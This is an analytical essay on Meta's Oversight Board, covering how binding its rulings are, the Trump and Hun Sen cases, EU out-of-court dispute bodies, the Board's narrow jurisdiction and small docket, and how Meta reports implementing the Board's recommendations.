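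None of that criticism cost Meta much, though. Meta does not have to change Community Notes when the Board objects to them, and the rulings it has promised to carry out concern particular posts. The Board has probably never come close to the limit of what Meta will tolerate, so the fact that Meta has kept it going for six years is weak evidence that Meta would accept an expensive ruling.

There are also signs that Meta now has less to lose by letting the Board go. Meta did not consult the Board before changing its rules in January 2025, and Clegg, one of the Board's strongest supporters inside the company, left that year. Meta could reasonably conclude from the reaction to its new rules that it can withdraw from such commitments and survive the criticism.

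However, Meta provided more money eight weeks after the threat to the Board became public. Bad publicity may have helped, but the two sides were already negotiating before the story appeared, and Meta might have paid the same sum anyway.

Google and Twitter each ended their councils on a particular day, which drew press coverage. Meta can instead pay a little less each year until the Board has too few staff to take many cases, then decline to renew it once few people still notice it. Board members could discourage this by threatening to resign together, as Axon's advisers did, but the threat is strongest while Meta still wants the Board's approval. If they waited until 2028, Meta might be ready to let the Board lapse anyway, and their resignations would matter little to it.

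## Which rulings the company must follow

Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's case decisions for as long as the Board exists, and both sides call those decisions binding. "Binding" can mean that a court will enforce a ruling through fines or the seizure of property, that the company has publicly promised to comply, or that it always does comply. A ruling can be binding in one sense but not the others, since debtors ignore enforceable judgments for years and companies sometimes follow advice they never promised to take. The Board's rulings on single posts are binding by promise and, so far, in practice, but probably not in court.

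### What Meta has promised

In September 2019, Facebook published a letter from Zuckerberg about the Charter, which committed the company to carrying out the Board's content decisions (Facebook, 2019). Under the current Charter, the Board can order Meta to allow or remove a post and can uphold or reverse a designation that led to a warning screen, but anything else it writes is advice.

The promise is weaker for copies of a post. When Facebook announced the Charter, it wrote that it would apply a ruling to other copies as far as technically and operationally feasible. The Charter only requires the company to analyse whether doing so is feasible, and only for identical content in a parallel context. A second upload of the councillor's faked video by someone mocking her would probably qualify, but a news report that showed the clip to expose it probably would not. According to Facebook's *Responding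 to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021), staff act on the post itself first and then turn to the copies. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Meta had missed any, because Meta judges what it has the capacity to do.

The Charter names no means of enforcement. The Board cannot fine Meta, and the Charter gives users no right to sue over a ruling that Meta ignores. By contrast, the winner of an arbitration can usually ask a court to enforce the award. Meta does have a contract with the company that runs the Board, but the Charter describes it as an agreement to provide services to Meta. A consumer protection agency might argue that Meta deceives users if it breaks its public promise to follow the rulings, but nobody has had occasion to test that argument. Douek concludes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the rulings "technically bind no one".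 *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future* rejects comparisons with domestic courts because those courts work within an established legal system that has enforcement powers.

Still, Meta cannot delete the promise on its own. Changing the Charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Meta can propose changes to the part of the Bylaws that sets its own deadlines, but the trustees must consent. If a change would take away one of the Board's existing powers, two-thirds of the members must also consent. To escape an unwelcome ruling, Meta would have to break the promise openly or rely on the exception for rulings that could be illegal to carry out.

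That exception gives governments more power over a ruling than Meta has. Before Meta restores a post, its lawyers check whether the law requires the company to block it. Under the Oversight Board's Bylaws, Meta may also block a post that the Board has already restored if the company receives a valid legal notice against the post.

Meta says on its website that it has implemented every Board decision. This is self-reported, but a refusal would be easy to spot because each ruling concerns a particular post and the Board must report every year on how promptly Meta acts. Douek (2021), in *Facebook's Responses in the Trump Case*, harshly criticized the company's responses to the Board's advice but accepted that the Board makes the final decision on the individual post or account in a case.

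### Trump's suspension

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, Donald Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home and said "We love you." In a written post later that day, he called them great patriots. Facebook removed both posts and blocked him for 24 hours, then extended the block "indefinitely" the next day. He had 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram. On 21 January, the day after he left office, Facebook announced that it had asked the Board whether it had been right to block him, and had also asked for advice on suspending political leaders.

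On 5 May the Board upheld the suspension, because both posts broke the rule against praising people engaged in violence and there was a continuing risk of more violence. It rejected the indefinite length, because Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend a user for a fixed time or disable an account permanently, and did not include an open-ended ban with no criteria for lifting it. The Board accused Facebook of imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to avoid its own responsibilities. It refused to choose a penalty and gave the company six months to set one and justify it.

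Clegg (2021) pointed out the same day, in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, that the Board had not specified how long the penalty should be. On 4 June, Clegg (2021) announced in *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years* that Facebook would suspend Trump for two years, counted from 7 January. This was the heaviest penalty under the company's new rules for such cases. When the two years were up, Facebook would ask experts whether the danger to the public had receded, and could extend the ban if not. The Oversight Board acknowledged that the company had met its deadline.

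In January 2023 Meta decided that the danger had receded and announced that it would let Trump back. It had briefed the Oversight Board's leaders on its process earlier that month and told them the result a day before the announcement. The Board said that the decision "sat with Meta alone" and asked for more details of the risk assessment.

Because of the ruling, Facebook had to replace its open-ended ban on Trump with a fixed one, and it wrote penalties for public figures, which it had lacked. Few accounts can have mattered more than his to the company's relations with American politicians. But the Board left Facebook to decide how long Trump would stay off the platform, the most politically important part of the decision. Douek thought both sides had compromised. The two-year suspension was a substantial penalty, but it would end before the next presidential election.

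The Board had also relied on Facebook's false statement that it had never applied its newsworthiness allowance to Trump's accounts. The allowance keeps some rule-breaking posts up in the public interest. In June, Douek noted, Facebook admitted that it had applied the allowance twice. The Charter gives the Board no way to penalize the company for a wrong answer.

In the Board's defence, courts often do much the same. A judge who finds a government agency's decision arbitrary will usually send it back, because the agency has the expertise and should answer for the result. The Board reasoned similarly that creating penalties was Facebook's job. But an agency that repeats its mistake can expect another lawsuit. Users could appeal only decisions about particular pieces of content, so the Board could review the two-year penalty and the later decision to end it only if the company referred them.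 Meta did not ask the Board to rule on Trump's return.

### Hun Sen's video

In January 2023 Hun Sen, who had governed Cambodia since 1985, streamed a speech on his Facebook page. He told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the legal system and "a bat", and he talked of sending gangsters to their homes. The video got about 600,000 views. Three users reported it, but Meta's automated systems closed the reports without human review. On appeal, two human reviewers saw no violation. Meta's specialists found that the video did break the rule on violence and incitement, but they left it up as newsworthy. A user appealed to the Board, and Meta also referred the case.

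The Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (29 June 2023) required Meta to remove the video. It also recommended that Meta immediately suspend Hun Sen's page and Instagram account for at least six months. Meta had to respond to that recommendation but did not have to follow it.

Meta removed the video and applied its ordinary penalties for a violation. On 28 August, the last day of its 60-day period, it refused the suspension. Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023) explains that the company designed its rules on suspending public figures for crises of limited length, and that conditions in Cambodia did not qualify as a crisis. Meta argued that applying the rules to long-running repression could lead to an indefinite suspension, which the Board had objected to in Trump's case. This is a weak answer to the Board's proposal that Meta set a definite period of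 at least six months and reassess the risk before it ended.

The delay also mattered. The Board had wanted an immediate suspension, with an election due on 23 July. Meta replied five weeks after the election, when Hun Sen's son was already prime minister.

Suspending Hun Sen could have hurt Meta's business in Cambodia. VOA's *Critics Skewer Meta for Not Suspending Former Cambodia Leader's Facebook Account* reports that he closed his account after the Board's ruling and suggested that he might block Facebook in the country, then returned on 20 July. Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account* reports that after Meta refused to suspend him, the government announced that the company could keep operating in Cambodia. The government also banned the Board's 22 members from the country. Daron Tan of the International Commission of Jurists,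 a human rights group, told VOA that Meta knew what a suspension might lead to. This does not prove that Meta refused for commercial reasons. Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought the decision might have been sound, given the change of leader, but that Meta had made it less credible by overriding its own Board.

Removing the video reversed a decision by Meta's specialists, who had known that it broke the rules and chosen to keep it up. The removal also carried some political risk, because Hun Sen was angry partly about the order to take the video down. But the video had been up for more than five months by the time of the ruling, and Hun Sen kept about 14 million followers.

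### European rulings that do not bind

Users in the EU can also turn to out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, which, unlike the Board, have a basis in law. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares the two models and finds that both aim to give users more remedies and make platforms more accountable, but they differ in how they decide cases and what redress they offer.

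Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users challenge a platform's decision about content or accounts before any certified dispute body. The body cannot impose a solution, and either side can still go to court. Platforms must tell users about this option and engage with the body in good faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, charges users little or nothing, and recovers most of its costs from the platforms. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years, after checking that it is independent of the platforms, has the necessary expertise and works under fair, public rules.

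The law therefore requires platforms to take part but not to obey. No law requires Meta to take part in the Board's process, but Meta has promised to obey the Board.

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body certified in Ireland, began accepting disputes in November 2024. It started with a one-time grant from the same trust that funds the Oversight Board, and it now charges the platforms a fee for each dispute it decides. Its staff review the disputed content to check whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform has not sent the content within 30 days, they may decide for the user by default. A default ruling is therefore not evidence that the platform was wrong about the post.

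The figures below come from two Appeals Centre Europe reports, *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) and *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). The periods overlap by five months, so the columns can't be added together.

| | Nov 2024 – Aug 2025 | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | 9,822 | more than 24,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 3,337 | 12,400 |
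| Decisions made | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Defaults, platform sent nothing | 52% | 72% |
| Overturned after review | 25% | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 23% | 12% |
| Overturned, as a share of reviewed cases | 52% | 59% |

In the later period, platforms lost 88% of cases if defaults count as defeats, but 59% of the cases that someone reviewed. The 59% covers only decisions that people chose to dispute, so it is weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong in general.

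Most default rulings concern suspended accounts. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. In some cases, platforms told the Centre that they could not find the content. Whatever the reason, a platform that sends nothing avoids a reasoned finding against it and receives only a default ruling, which it can ignore.

Platforms carry out a much smaller share of the Centre's rulings than Meta does of the Board's. By the end of August 2025, the Centre had overturned roughly 1,000 of Meta's decisions, most of them by default. Meta was confirmed to have carried out about 100 of these rulings, which was about one in ten overall and around half of those it had answered. It may have carried out others later, because more than half of the Centre's decisions that year came in August. TikTok had answered 20 rulings by the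 end of August and carried out ten.

The later report gives no overall rate, because platforms do not consistently tell the Centre what they have done. In one group of cases, three civil society organisations brought the Centre more than 1,000 disputes over alleged hate speech in which its staff could examine the post. The Centre ruled against the platform in 68% of them, but it knew of only a handful of those rulings that had been carried out. Platforms had rejected the others or not replied. The system does help some people. In March 2026, for example, Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude that it had wrongly removed.

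Meta obeys the Board much more reliably than it obeys the Centre, even though the Centre has a statute behind it, so legal backing does not explain the difference. The Centre's rulings are numerous and mostly private, and the platforms never promised to follow them. The Board publishes a few dozen rulings a year, each with a named case that journalists can check. Obeying a few dozen rulings also takes much less work than obeying 10,000.

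### What obedience costs

The argument for treating the Board's binding rulings as a constraint is that Meta carries them out and they pass the counterfactual, reversal and stakes tests.

The record supports the claim about compliance, at least for the posts themselves. The ruling on Hun Sen's video, like the one on the councillor's, also does well on the counterfactual test, because Meta had deliberately kept the video up, and on the reversal test, because Meta could not restore it without openly breaking its promise. The stakes test is harder to pass.

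By a rough calculation, obeying the Board's rulings on posts costs Meta little. Suppose that a thousand views of a post earn Meta $10 in advertising, and that every post the Board rules on has 600,000 views, as many as Hun Sen's video. Removing one would cost Meta $6,000. The Board issued 34 decisions in 2024, excluding summary decisions, so even if it had ordered Meta to remove a post every time, the total would have been $204,000. Meta took in about $164 billion that year, or $204,000 roughly every 40 seconds. This overstates the loss, because people who don't see one post usually see another, with advertisements around it. Running the Board costs $30 million a year or more, about 150 times the estimated loss.

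A single post can also anger a government, and Douek wrote in 2021 that the Board had already pushed Facebook to resist political pressure in places like Turkey and India. However, the Bylaws exclude many such cases from review. A case is ineligible if the post is illegal in a country connected with it and a decision to allow it could lead the government to act against Meta. The Bylaws have no matching exception for Board orders to *remove* a post that a government likes. The ruling on Hun Sen's video is therefore the best example of a binding decision with real stakes for Meta, though he left Facebook for three weeks at most.

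A ruling can affect more than one post, because it applies to copies and guides later decisions, as the Board's defenders could also point out. But Meta decides whether it can act on the copies, and for similar posts it has promised only that the Board's decisions will inform its policy.

Rulings on accounts could be harder for Meta to follow. If Meta had asked the Board in 2023 to rule on Hun Sen's account as well as his video, it might have had to choose between breaking its promise to follow the Board's rulings and suspending a ruler who was hinting that he would block Facebook. The Board's pilot ruling on an account ban in June 2026 did not test whether Meta would keep that promise, because it upheld what Meta had already done.

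## Which decisions reach the body, and how many

Users could ask the Board to rule on Hun Sen's video, but only Meta could have referred his account, because users could not bring disputes about accounts. A body's jurisdiction is the kinds of decision it may review, and its docket is the set of cases it takes up. A parking tribunal might hear every appeal that drivers file but have power over nothing except parking fines. The Board may consider a dispute about almost any post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, but it decides only a few dozen a year. A small docket leaves most users without a hearing, but a narrow jurisdiction can protect the company more because it excludes whole areas of the business from review.

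### What users may appeal

Facebook widened the Board's jurisdiction in stages. When it presented the first Bylaws in January 2020, Facebook (2020) said users could at first appeal only the removal of their own content. Requests to take down other people's posts, and appeals over groups and pages, would come later.

The Board could therefore help people whom Facebook had wrongly silenced. But if a user reported a harmful post, such as a threat, and Facebook left it up, the Board could hear the case only if Facebook referred it. In April 2021, Facebook began letting users appeal these decisions too (Rosen, *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram*, 2021). Without this change, nobody could have appealed to the Board over the councillor's video.

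Later additions were smaller. In 2022 the Board gained the power to order a warning screen over a post, and in early 2024 it began to accept disputes from Threads. Under the Oversight Board's Bylaws of June 2025, users could still appeal only over individual pieces of content, such as posts, photos, videos and comments. The Bylaws listed groups, pages, profiles, events and advertisements as things that people would be able to appeal "in the future". The same list included posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false, although Meta had announced the end of its American fact-checking programme that January. Unless Meta reconsiders, it also excludes Marketplace listings, fundraisers, Facebook Dating, private messages, decisions about intellectual property, and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger.

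Neither list covers how Meta ranks posts, recommends accounts or designs its products. The Board decides whether a particular post should stay up, come down or carry a warning, and Meta's choice of which posts to push into millions of feeds is not a decision of that kind. In the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the co-chairs expressed interest in demotion, where a platform limits a post's reach without telling its author, but the following year's Bylaws gave users no appeal against it. Users in the EU have a legal right to contest such "shadow bans" through the platform's own complaint system or before an out-of-court body.

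Meta could also narrow what users may appeal. The members' veto over a loss of powers does not cover the part of the Bylaws that sets this. Meta can amend that part after consulting the Board, as long as the change does not contradict the Charter and the trustees consent. The trustees may not refuse unreasonably.

### The pilot on disabled accounts

Since 2020, Board members have received many complaints from people who lost their accounts, but the rules have not allowed them to hear any of these as appeals. Filing an appeal also requires an active Facebook or Instagram account, so someone whom Meta has banned from both cannot contest the removal of the post that led to the ban.

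According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025), the Board had been discussing accounts with Meta for over a year before they agreed on a pilot. Meta would refer one case, and the Board would use it to work out how to handle others. The case concerned the ban on the user who had put a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board announced it on 20 January 2026 and upheld the ban on 4 June, 135 days later.

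The panel learned things about Meta's penalties that users could not have found out. Meta told the Oversight Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It temporarily blocks them from broadcasting live, and the next step is a permanent ban. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the lesser penalty has no effect on many people. The panel also found that two of Meta's public pages contradicted each other. According to one, a 30-day restriction could follow five violations, and according to the other, it took ten.

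But in the pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations, so Meta had no duty to reply within 60 days. The Board expects to make recommendations in later account cases. Carozza told Engadget that it was too soon to know whether users would ever get a regular appeal against bans.

For now, Meta picks the bans that the Board reviews, and it has little reason to start with the doubtful ones. Many commenters on the pilot wrote that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. One of their cases would have tested the company much harder than that of a user who threatened a journalist.

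### Who brings the cases

Users submit nearly all the cases that reach the Board. Meta referred 39 of the 398,597 cases submitted in 2023 and eight of the 558,235 submitted in 2024. Its few referrals still matter because Meta may refer things that users cannot appeal. Trump's suspension and the account ban both reached the Board that way.

Platformer's sources said in April 2026 that referrals had slowed, but the slowdown probably began earlier, since the yearly number had already fallen from 39 to eight. Meta does still refer some significant matters. In the second half of 2025, the Board accepted Meta's request for an opinion on expanding Community Notes worldwide, as Turner reported, and agreed to review the account ban.

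Meta also has some control over which user appeals the Board hears. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024), the Board's shortlist goes to Meta's lawyers, who can remove cases that the Bylaws make ineligible, such as those that could bring criminal liability. Meta must explain each exclusion to the Board, whose staff keep statistics on the exclusions.

Meta cannot end an eligible case once it is under way, even by reversing its own decision, as the Board held in the breast cancer case. It can, however, withdraw a request for advice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Meta temporarily allowed users to call for violence against Russian soldiers and Vladimir Putin. It also asked the Board how to moderate posts about the war, including pictures of dead bodies and videos of prisoners, but later withdrew the request, citing "ongoing safety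 and security concerns". Meta had never withdrawn a request for advice before, according to The Verge's *Meta withdraws ask for Oversight Board's advice on Russia-Ukraine war* (2022).

Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* gives the reported reasons. Russia had accused Meta of extremist activities, and Meta's lawyers and security staff feared that the authorities would use anything the Board wrote against employees or their families. The worry was serious, since Russian agents had reportedly threatened Apple and Google employees with jail the year before. Meta also kept its policy on calls for violence, so it was not simply giving in to Moscow. But Platformer pointed out that the danger already existed when Meta asked for the opinion, and concluded that critics had been right to predict that Facebook would make the decisions itself once the stakes were high enough.

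The Board replied that it understood the concerns but was disappointed, and it did not write the opinion without a request. In 2023 it reached one of the same questions through a single case, when it upheld Meta's decision to leave up a video of Armenian prisoners of war behind a warning screen. It had no such way to reach the wider questions about the war in Ukraine, because Meta had asked them and could withdraw them.

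### How many cases, and how fast

The table compares the number of decisions the Board published with the number of appeals it received. The figures come from the Oversight Board's annual reports, including the *2022 Annual Report* (2023), except for the count of 12 decisions in 2022, which comes from Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board says the company's rules are (slowly) changing*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
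|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals received (with Meta's referrals) | nearly 1.3 million | 398,597 | 558,235 |
| Standard and expedited decisions | 12 | 24 | 34 |
| Summary decisions | none | 29 | 31 |
| All decisions | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Appeals per decision | about 108,000 | about 7,500 | about 8,600 |

In 2024, the Board decided about one in 8,600 appeals. This figure is approximate because some decisions concern appeals from the previous year and some cover several posts. The chance of a full ruling, excluding summary decisions, was 34 ÷ 558,235, or one in 16,400, almost the same as in 2023.

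The odds of an appeal being reviewed were far worse in 2022, and they improved partly because people appealed less. In its report for 2023, the Board did not explain the drop in appeals. The drop had begun by the last quarter of 2022, when users submitted 193,137 cases, according to Fortune's *Meta's Oversight Board promises to make faster Facebook and Instagram moderation decisions* (2023). The quarterly average that year was about 325,000. The number of cases the Board takes does not seem to have collapsed since then, despite the funding cuts. By October 2026, the Board had numbered that year's cases up to 51, using five of those numbers for the account ban.

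The account ban case took 45 days longer than the Board's 90-day target. Expedited review can be much quicker. The first two expedited rulings, on posts about the war between Israel and Hamas, came 12 days after the Board announced the cases. But the Board issued only two expedited rulings a year in 2023 and 2024. The public has usually lost interest in a post by the time the Board rules on it, so the ruling is mainly useful for later posts.

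### When Meta reverses itself

Summary decisions account for most of the growth in the Board's output since 2022. They exist because Meta reconsiders its decision on a post when the Board shortlists the case, and often finds that it was wrong. In 2022 Meta reversed itself in 32 of the 50 shortlisted cases. By February 2023 it had done so about 80 times, mostly to restore posts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* (2023). That month the Board announced that it would start publishing short decisions on such cases.

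Meta's 32 reversals show how little attention the posts had received before, even though each user had already appealed to Meta and lost. They don't show that Meta gets two-thirds of its decisions wrong, because the Board looks for difficult cases. Shortlisting led to remedies for more people in 2022 than the Board's rulings did, as the Board published only 12 decisions. Meta could have given the shortlisted posts a careful second look without any Board, but it did so only when outsiders were about to examine them.

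Internal complaint systems work on a far larger scale. Platforms in the EU have to let users contest moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. These figures cover many companies, each judging its own decisions, so they are weak evidence of how many of the other 70% were right. Independent out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

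A European user with an eligible dispute is much more likely to get a ruling from an out-of-court body than from the Board, where a ruling is very unlikely. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made 83 decisions for every 100 eligible disputes it received, and by August 2025 it had cut its average handling time to a few weeks. Platforms often ignore its rulings, however, so they are less likely to be carried out than the Board's, which Meta obeys.

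### A cartoon with three views

Defenders of a small docket argue that a few well-chosen cases can do what millions of complaints cannot. Their best example is the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), which concerns a cartoon that Meta removed from Facebook in January 2022.

Meta's software removed a cartoon that a Colombian user had posted as a comment 16 months earlier, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police, with three officers beating someone on the ground. Only three people had seen it, and nobody had reported it. The software removed it because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks hold digital fingerprints of pictures and videos that human reviewers have judged to break the rules, and the software can delete every copy it finds. A reviewer had put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations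 by mistake. Meta normally required two reviewers to agree before an image entered such a bank, but this safeguard failed.

The software deleted other copies too, and 215 users appealed. Meta's reviewers sided with 210 of them, or 98%, and restored the posts, but left the cartoon in the bank. Meta's engineers received an automatic alert about the successful appeals, but a month later nobody had acted on it. The Colombian user was among the few who lost, because a reviewer decided the cartoon broke a different rule.

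When the Board selected the case, Meta removed the cartoon from the bank, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on the people who had posted them. The 210 successful appeals had each corrected only one result of the mistake. The Board asked Meta 26 questions about how the banks work, and Meta fully answered 24. A body that had to decide every appeal quickly might have upheld the 211th user's complaint without investigating the banks. According to the Oversight Board's five-year review, Meta has since created a team to manage the banks and a mechanism that detects spikes in wrongful removals.

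The case is a better example of finding a fault than of constraining Meta. Meta had no interest in deleting the cartoon and lost nothing by fixing the bank, but it barred the Board from publishing how many copies it had removed. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta also declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they could confuse people without more context. So outsiders cannot tell how many other harmless images are still in the banks, or whether the new mechanism finds them.

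Because the Board chooses its cases, it can also look beyond the places that file the most appeals. In 2023 the United States and Canada produced 38% of appeals and sub-Saharan Africa 2%, but over half of the Board's decisions concerned countries outside the rich West. Carozza told Platformer that the Board's value was greatest in those countries. Platformer itself concluded that the Board may do the most good in the places that matter least to Meta's leaders.

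Jan Penfrat, a digital rights campaigner, argued in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) that effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster" and would need power to change how Meta's platforms work. Size alone would not be enough. Even if the Board decided ten times as many cases as in 2024, an appeal would have a one in 860 chance of being decided, and all 650 rulings would still concern particular posts or, when Meta allowed it, accounts.

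Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, which depends on how long people stay and what Meta shows them. Its choices about both affect the Board's cases but are never the subject of one. In the account ruling, some members asked whether Meta's design rewards provocateurs, but the panel had no design decision before it to overturn. In 2025 the Board ruled for the first time on a faked celebrity endorsement, a common kind of scam, but the case let it judge only one video. The projected $16 billion from scams and banned goods, on which the Board stayed silent, came from decisions about which advertisers to accept and how strictly to check them. Advertisements are still on the list of things users will be able to appeal later.

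## What happens to policy recommendations

The Board cannot hear appeals about how Meta designs its products, but it can give advice about it. In the Trump case, it recommended that Facebook study whether its design and policy choices had helped spread the claim that the election was stolen and had fuelled the violence of 6 January 2021. The Board gave Facebook's reply its lowest grade and noted that the company had published nothing to show it had done the study.

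Recommendations could therefore limit Meta far more than rulings on single posts, if Meta followed them. In its five-year review, the Oversight Board claims that Meta has implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board has made. The Board's own published figures support a rate of about 34%.

### How Meta and the Board grade the answers

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a page that the company updates every few months, gives each recommendation one of five responses:

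- "Implementing fully" means that Meta agrees and has made the change or will make it.
- "Implementing in part" means that Meta agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, some related work.
- "Assessing feasibility" commits Meta only to looking into the idea.
- "Work Meta already does" means that Meta sees no need to change anything.
- "No further action" is a refusal, either because Meta finds the idea impractical or because it disagrees about how to reach the goal.

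Another column gives the status of the work. A recommendation can therefore count as "implementing fully" for years before Meta does anything about it.

The Oversight Board grades Meta twice. According to *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, the Board first checks whether Meta's reply addressed every part of the recommendation, gave a timeline and committed to action. A reply that does all three is "comprehensive", even if Meta later refuses to carry out the recommendation. In the Goebbels case, the Board asked Facebook to publish its list of dangerous organisations and people, and rated the reply comprehensive although Facebook studied the idea and then declined to publish the list.

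A committee of Board members then tracks and grades what Meta does. The top grades require published evidence. The committee labels a recommendation "omitted or reframed" when Meta has misunderstood the request.

### Where the 75% comes from

The Oversight Board's annual report for 2023 and the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) both include a full breakdown.

| Board's assessment | May 2024 | August 2025 |
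|---|---|---|
| Full implementation, with published proof | 45 | 60 |
| Partial implementation, with published proof | 30 | 47 |
| Progress reported | 81 | 89 |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing work, without published proof | 42 | 47 |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 15 | 12 |
| Declined | 32 | 34 |
| Omitted or reframed | 16 | 26 |
| Awaiting Meta's first response | 5 | not listed |
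| All recommendations | 266 | 317 |

The rows for August 2025 add up to 315, two short of the total. The missing two are probably recommendations that Meta had not yet answered. The adoption rate depends on which rows count as success.

| What counts as success | May 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The first four rows | 198 ÷ 266 = 74% | 243 ÷ 317 = 77% |
| Leaving out work without published proof | 156 ÷ 266 = 59% | 196 ÷ 317 = 62% |
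| Leaving out work in progress too | 75 ÷ 266 = 28% | 107 ÷ 317 = 34% |
| Full implementation with proof only | 45 ÷ 266 = 17% | 60 ÷ 317 = 19% |

The 2024 report put the share at 74%, although its own table gives 77%, and explained that this included work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Four months later, the five-year review said that Meta "has implemented" 75%, without that explanation.

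Earlier headline figures were lower. The 2023 report led with the 75 recommendations (a count, not a percentage) for which the Board had proof of implementation. The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* added work in progress and reached 146 of 251, or 58%. Most of the apparent improvement in Meta's cooperation between that 58% and the later 74% comes from counting more categories of response, since the share on the broadest definition was already 74% in May 2024.

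The strict count treats recent recommendations that Meta is still working on as failures. Without the 89 recommendations in progress and the two missing ones, 226 remain, and the Board has proof of action on 107 of them, or 47%. The row for unproven work also combines changes that Meta may have made with things it was already doing, so 34% is a minimum. The proven share rose by about six points in 15 months, during which Meta provided proof for 32 more recommendations and the Board issued 51 new ones.

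### A newer count from Meta's own table

Meta's table of 7 August 2026 can be used for a later count, though it relies on the company's assessment of its own performance. Meta answered 107 recommendations between February 2024 and that date.

| Meta's position, August 2026 | Answered Feb–Dec 2024 | Answered since Jan 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, in full or in part | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| Promised, in progress | 11 | 19 | 30 |
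| Assessing feasibility | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Work Meta already does | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No further action | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 47 | 60 | 107 |

Meta regards 35 of the 107 recommendations (33%) as complete, but only 16 of those as fully complete. It has completed 27 of the 47 recommendations it answered in 2024 (57%), but only 8 of the 60 it has answered since then (13%).

Some of the newer recommendations will be implemented in time, but many of those under assessment may not be. Meta was still assessing 29 recommendations and had been assessing 20 of them for more than a year. The oldest assessment, of whether each of Meta's content rules should include a section on the exceptions that apply, began in July 2024, so after two years it is hard to distinguish from a refusal.

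Meta counts these as successes in its preferred figure. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company is "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations. By the same definition, the figure for the newer group is (35 + 30 + 29) ÷ 107 = 88%. Meta (2022) already used this definition, and the figure then was 75%.

The table is also an unreliable guide to timing. The June 2026 version of Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed only 11 of these recommendations as complete, and the August version listed 35. Much of the increase probably came from Meta recording finished work late, since it can hardly have completed 24 recommendations in two months. For example, Meta had been labelling AI content since May 2024, but in June 2026 it still listed the recommendations behind that change as in progress.

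A larger problem is that Meta and the Board disagree about what "complete" means. The Board usually ends a recommendation with the evidence it would accept that Meta has carried it out. In 2024, Meta was replacing CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see what was spreading on Facebook, with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to admit former CrowdTangle users to the new library within three weeks of their applying. It would consider this done when Meta shared a list of those users and their waiting times showing that at least 75% had waited three weeks or less. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy. It pointed to a new application portal and declared the recommendation complete.

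Two more examples are harder to excuse. In June 2026 Meta listed the Board's request for accuracy data in the abortion case as partly implemented and complete, though the Board had reported six months earlier that it never received the data. In 2023 the Board recommended that Meta create and publish measures of how well its election work performs. Meta lists this recommendation as fully implemented, but in October 2026 the Board's co-chairs complained that the company still published no such measures.

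### What a refusal looks like

In spring 2026 the Board recommended that Meta create a separate rule for AI-generated content, apart from its rule on misinformation. The new rule would have covered how Meta records where a file came from, when it applies AI labels, and when users must disclose that they used AI. Meta refused on 8 May. It refused none of the other six recommendations from the case, though it put two of them under assessment.

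Meta has a reasonable defence. In 2024 the Board had advised that the rule on manipulated media should apply however someone made or altered the content, and Meta adopted that advice. A separate rule for AI content could seem to bring back the distinction the Board had asked Meta to drop. The two positions are compatible, though, because the Board was proposing to gather the rules on labels and disclosure in one place, not to ban content because a machine made it. Meta could also have had practical reasons, since a rule for every use of AI would cover a huge number of harmless posts.

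An open refusal tells users more than two years of assessment does, and the Board can criticise it. The Board did so in effect four months later, when it ruled on the councillor's video and found Meta's approach to deepfakes inadequate. Meta also sometimes withdraws a promise. In June 2026 it still said it would partly implement a tool for correcting notices that cite the wrong rule. By August it had changed its answer to "no further action". Over the same two months, it moved three other recommendations from assessment to refusal.

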